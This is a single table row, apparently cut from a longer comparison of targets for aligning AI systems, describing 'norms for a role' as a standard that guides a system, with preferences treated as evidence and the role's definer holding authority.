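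| Norms for a role | Preferences, as evidence about standards | Whoever defines the role | Debate about what the role requires | The role's standards deserve to guide the system |
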